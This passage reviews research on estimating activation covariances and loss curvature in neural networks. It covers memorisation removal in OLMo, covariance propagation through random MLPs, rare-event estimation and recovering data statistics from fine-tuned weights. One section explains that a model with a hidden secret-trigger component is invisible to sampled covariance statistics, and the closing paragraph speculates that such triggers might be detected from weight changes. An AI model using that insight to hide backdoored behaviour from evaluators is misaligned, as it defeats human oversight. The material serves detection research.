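*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to weights, using K-FAC, the 2015 approximation that pairs activations with gradients. For a weight matrix W, it computes the second-moment matrices M of the input activations and N of the gradients at the output. Both are uncentred, although the paper calls them covariances.

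Let v be an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue μ, and u an eigenvector of N with eigenvalue ν. Adding tuvᵀ to W, for small t, changes the output by t(vᵀa)u for an activation a, and changes the loss by about t(vᵀa)(uᵀg), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. If the activations and gradients are unrelated, the average square of the change in loss is close to t²μν. The product μν therefore estimates the loss's curvature along uvᵀ, which is how sharply the loss rises when W changes in that direction. Sampling the next token from the model's own predictions, instead of using the real one, makes the average square equal to the curvature and removes the need for labels.

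Earlier work had associated memorised examples with high curvature, but Merullo and colleagues found the opposite when they averaged over many texts. Both can be true. For example, if a memorised passage has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and occurs in one text out of 10,000, it adds 0.01 to the average, while a direction with a curvature of only 1 in every text averages 1.

They computed the matrices from about 20 million tokens for the MLP layers of OLMo-2-7B, whose training data are public. In layer 22, memorised text activated the lower half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. They then edited layers 23 to 25 by keeping the pairs of directions with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and removing the rest of each weight matrix.

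The table gives the percentage of memorised passages that the model still reproduced word for word. The two comparison methods remove the small singular values of W, which requires no activations, and train a mask on memorised text (BalancedSubnet):

| Method | Passages from training data | Historical quotes | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
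| Singular values of W | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit removed quotes far better than the method trained on memorised text, which was not trained on those quotes. But an edit based on the singular values of W did nearly as well, so in this model the activations and gradients added little to the removal itself. They helped more in a model with one billion parameters, where 28% of quotes survived the curvature edit and 40% survived the singular-value edit.

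The effect on other abilities is more informative. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on tests of logic and 93% to 99% on questions with the source text in the prompt, but 74% to 86% on questions answered from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one school problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. The edit damaged recall of rare kinds of facts, such as who runs a company, much more than recall of common ones.

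This fits a split between computation that many texts share and weights that only a few use, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised its arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues note that directions with low average curvature could also support precise, specialised computation. They used memorised text to decide which layers to edit, and they expect some memorised text to return after further training.

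### Inputs outside the sample

A sample average gives little weight to rare inputs and none to inputs missing from the sample. Suppose two models are identical except for a component that writes to the residual stream when a secret trigger appears. On prompts without the trigger, both models have the same activations, so every estimated covariance matrix is also the same, regardless of the estimator or the number of prompts.

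A rare state that occurs naturally causes the same difficulty. If it occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 independent prompts misses it about 90% of the time. If the sample includes it once, with a deviation δ from the mean, it adds only about δ²/10,000 to the variance in that direction. To double the variance, δ would have to be about 100 times the standard deviation in that direction.

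The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help estimate rare failures. In the example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

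### Computing the covariance from the weights

*Covariance propagation* is one way of using such structure. It calculates how a network transforms the mean and covariance of its inputs, without running any input through the network. For a network of alternating weight matrices and nonlinear functions, it works as follows:

1. Start with the mean m and covariance S of the inputs, which the researcher has to know.
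2. At a weight matrix W, replace m with Wm and S with WSWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a nonlinear function φ, treat its inputs as Gaussian and calculate the mean and covariance of its outputs.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

The third step has a known formula. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ are Gaussian,

Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = Σ (1/k!) cᵢₖ cⱼₖ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)ᵏ

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the numbers cᵢₖ depend on φ and on the mean and variance of Zᵢ. Take the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. The first coefficient is ½, so the first term is ½ × ½ × 0.5 = 0.125. The second term adds 0.020 and the rest add less than 0.001, which gives a covariance of 0.145 between the outputs.

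The outputs are not Gaussian, so treating them as Gaussian at the next layer introduces an error. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reduce this error by also tracking higher *cumulants*. A third-order cumulant measures joint dependence among three variables, and in the exclusive-or example it is the average of abc. Wu and colleagues tested the method by estimating the average output of networks with random, untrained weights over Gaussian inputs.

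They prove that for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of arithmetic when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when they had four.

Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for rare events. They estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using as much arithmetic as about 5,700 samples would take. That many samples are useless for estimating probabilities well below one in 5,700. Their method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

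Sampling still does better in several conditions. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. The theory also gives no advantage for narrow networks. ARC notes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its programs often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised them.

A contest that ARC ran in 2026 tested a much deeper case, with 32 layers of width 256. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, a manuscript whose text Claude Opus 5 wrote, compares covariance propagation with a trained version that corrects it at each layer. The table gives the mean squared error in millionths:

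| Estimate | Error |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 59 |
| Trained version | 16 |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling (evenly spread inputs) | 3.8 |
| Trained version, given the true means and second moments at every layer | 0.8 |

Sampling used as much arithmetic as the trained version, about twelve times what plain covariance propagation used. If sampling error is inversely proportional to the amount of arithmetic, sampling with only as much arithmetic as plain covariance propagation would have an error of about 45, close to that method's own error. The last row shows that accurate means and second moments would be enough to beat sampling here, but the method can't compute them accurately because errors build up over 32 layers.

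Applying the method to language models would be even harder. Training makes particular dependences among many neurons important, and ARC expects its methods would need extra information about which dependences to track. The method also needs an exact description of the input distribution, which exists for Gaussian noise but not for text. The published results don't cover attention or trained language models.

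Parulekar and Liu used a different method to estimate the probabilities of rare tokens in small transformers of one, two and four layers. They fitted a distribution to final-layer activations, then repeatedly kept the activations closest to producing a chosen token and moved them at random within the fitted distribution. They multiplied the fractions kept at each step to estimate the token's probability, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate on two of the three models than the one that recombines whitened activations, and nearly tied with it on the third. But they fitted the distribution to ordinary activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that distribution describes regions the sample never reached.

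### Estimating it from fine-tuned weights

Hameed and colleagues use the weight change Δ from fine-tuning to recover a second-moment matrix of a layer's inputs for data they do not have. Because Δ is a sum of terms gzᵀ (output gradient times input), ΔᵀΔ contains a term ‖g‖²zzᵀ for each example, plus terms for pairs of different examples.

They prove that the angle between ΔᵀΔ and the inputs' second-moment matrix is at most the sum of three errors. These come from pairs of different examples, any relationship between the size of the gradient and the activation, and changes in the activations during training. The proof assumes full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. All three errors were fairly small in a vision transformer they fine-tuned on eight image tasks.

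Suppose two examples have perpendicular inputs z₁ and z₂. If their gradients are also perpendicular, ΔᵀΔ is proportional to z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ, which is correct. If their gradients are equal, the cross terms between the examples make it proportional to (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ + z₂)ᵀ, which has rank 1 instead of 2.

The evidence for the estimate is mostly indirect. It was closer than the identity matrix to matrices computed from 300 samples, which is a low bar. Hameed and colleagues mainly used it to merge several fine-tuned models into one, and a good merged model doesn't require an accurate covariance, only one that weights the right directions. For a version of T5, an older language model, the merged model's average accuracy was 79.8%, against 74.7% for the next best method that used no data. When they merged three versions of OLMo-3-7B trained by reinforcement learning, their method came second, with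 54.2% against 55.1%.

The method gives the matrix only up to an unknown scale, and it needs both the original and the fine-tuned weights. Low-rank fine-tuning limits it further, because if the added matrices have rank 16, ΔᵀΔ has at most 16 nonzero eigenvalues, no matter how many directions the inputs occupy.

ΔᵀΔ describes the fine-tuning data rather than general text, which could be useful when a developer has kept those data private. The factor ‖g‖² also gives more weight to examples that the model initially predicted badly, so a rare trigger in the fine-tuning data might stand out more in ΔᵀΔ than in an ordinary second-moment matrix of the same data. Hameed and colleagues did not test this.
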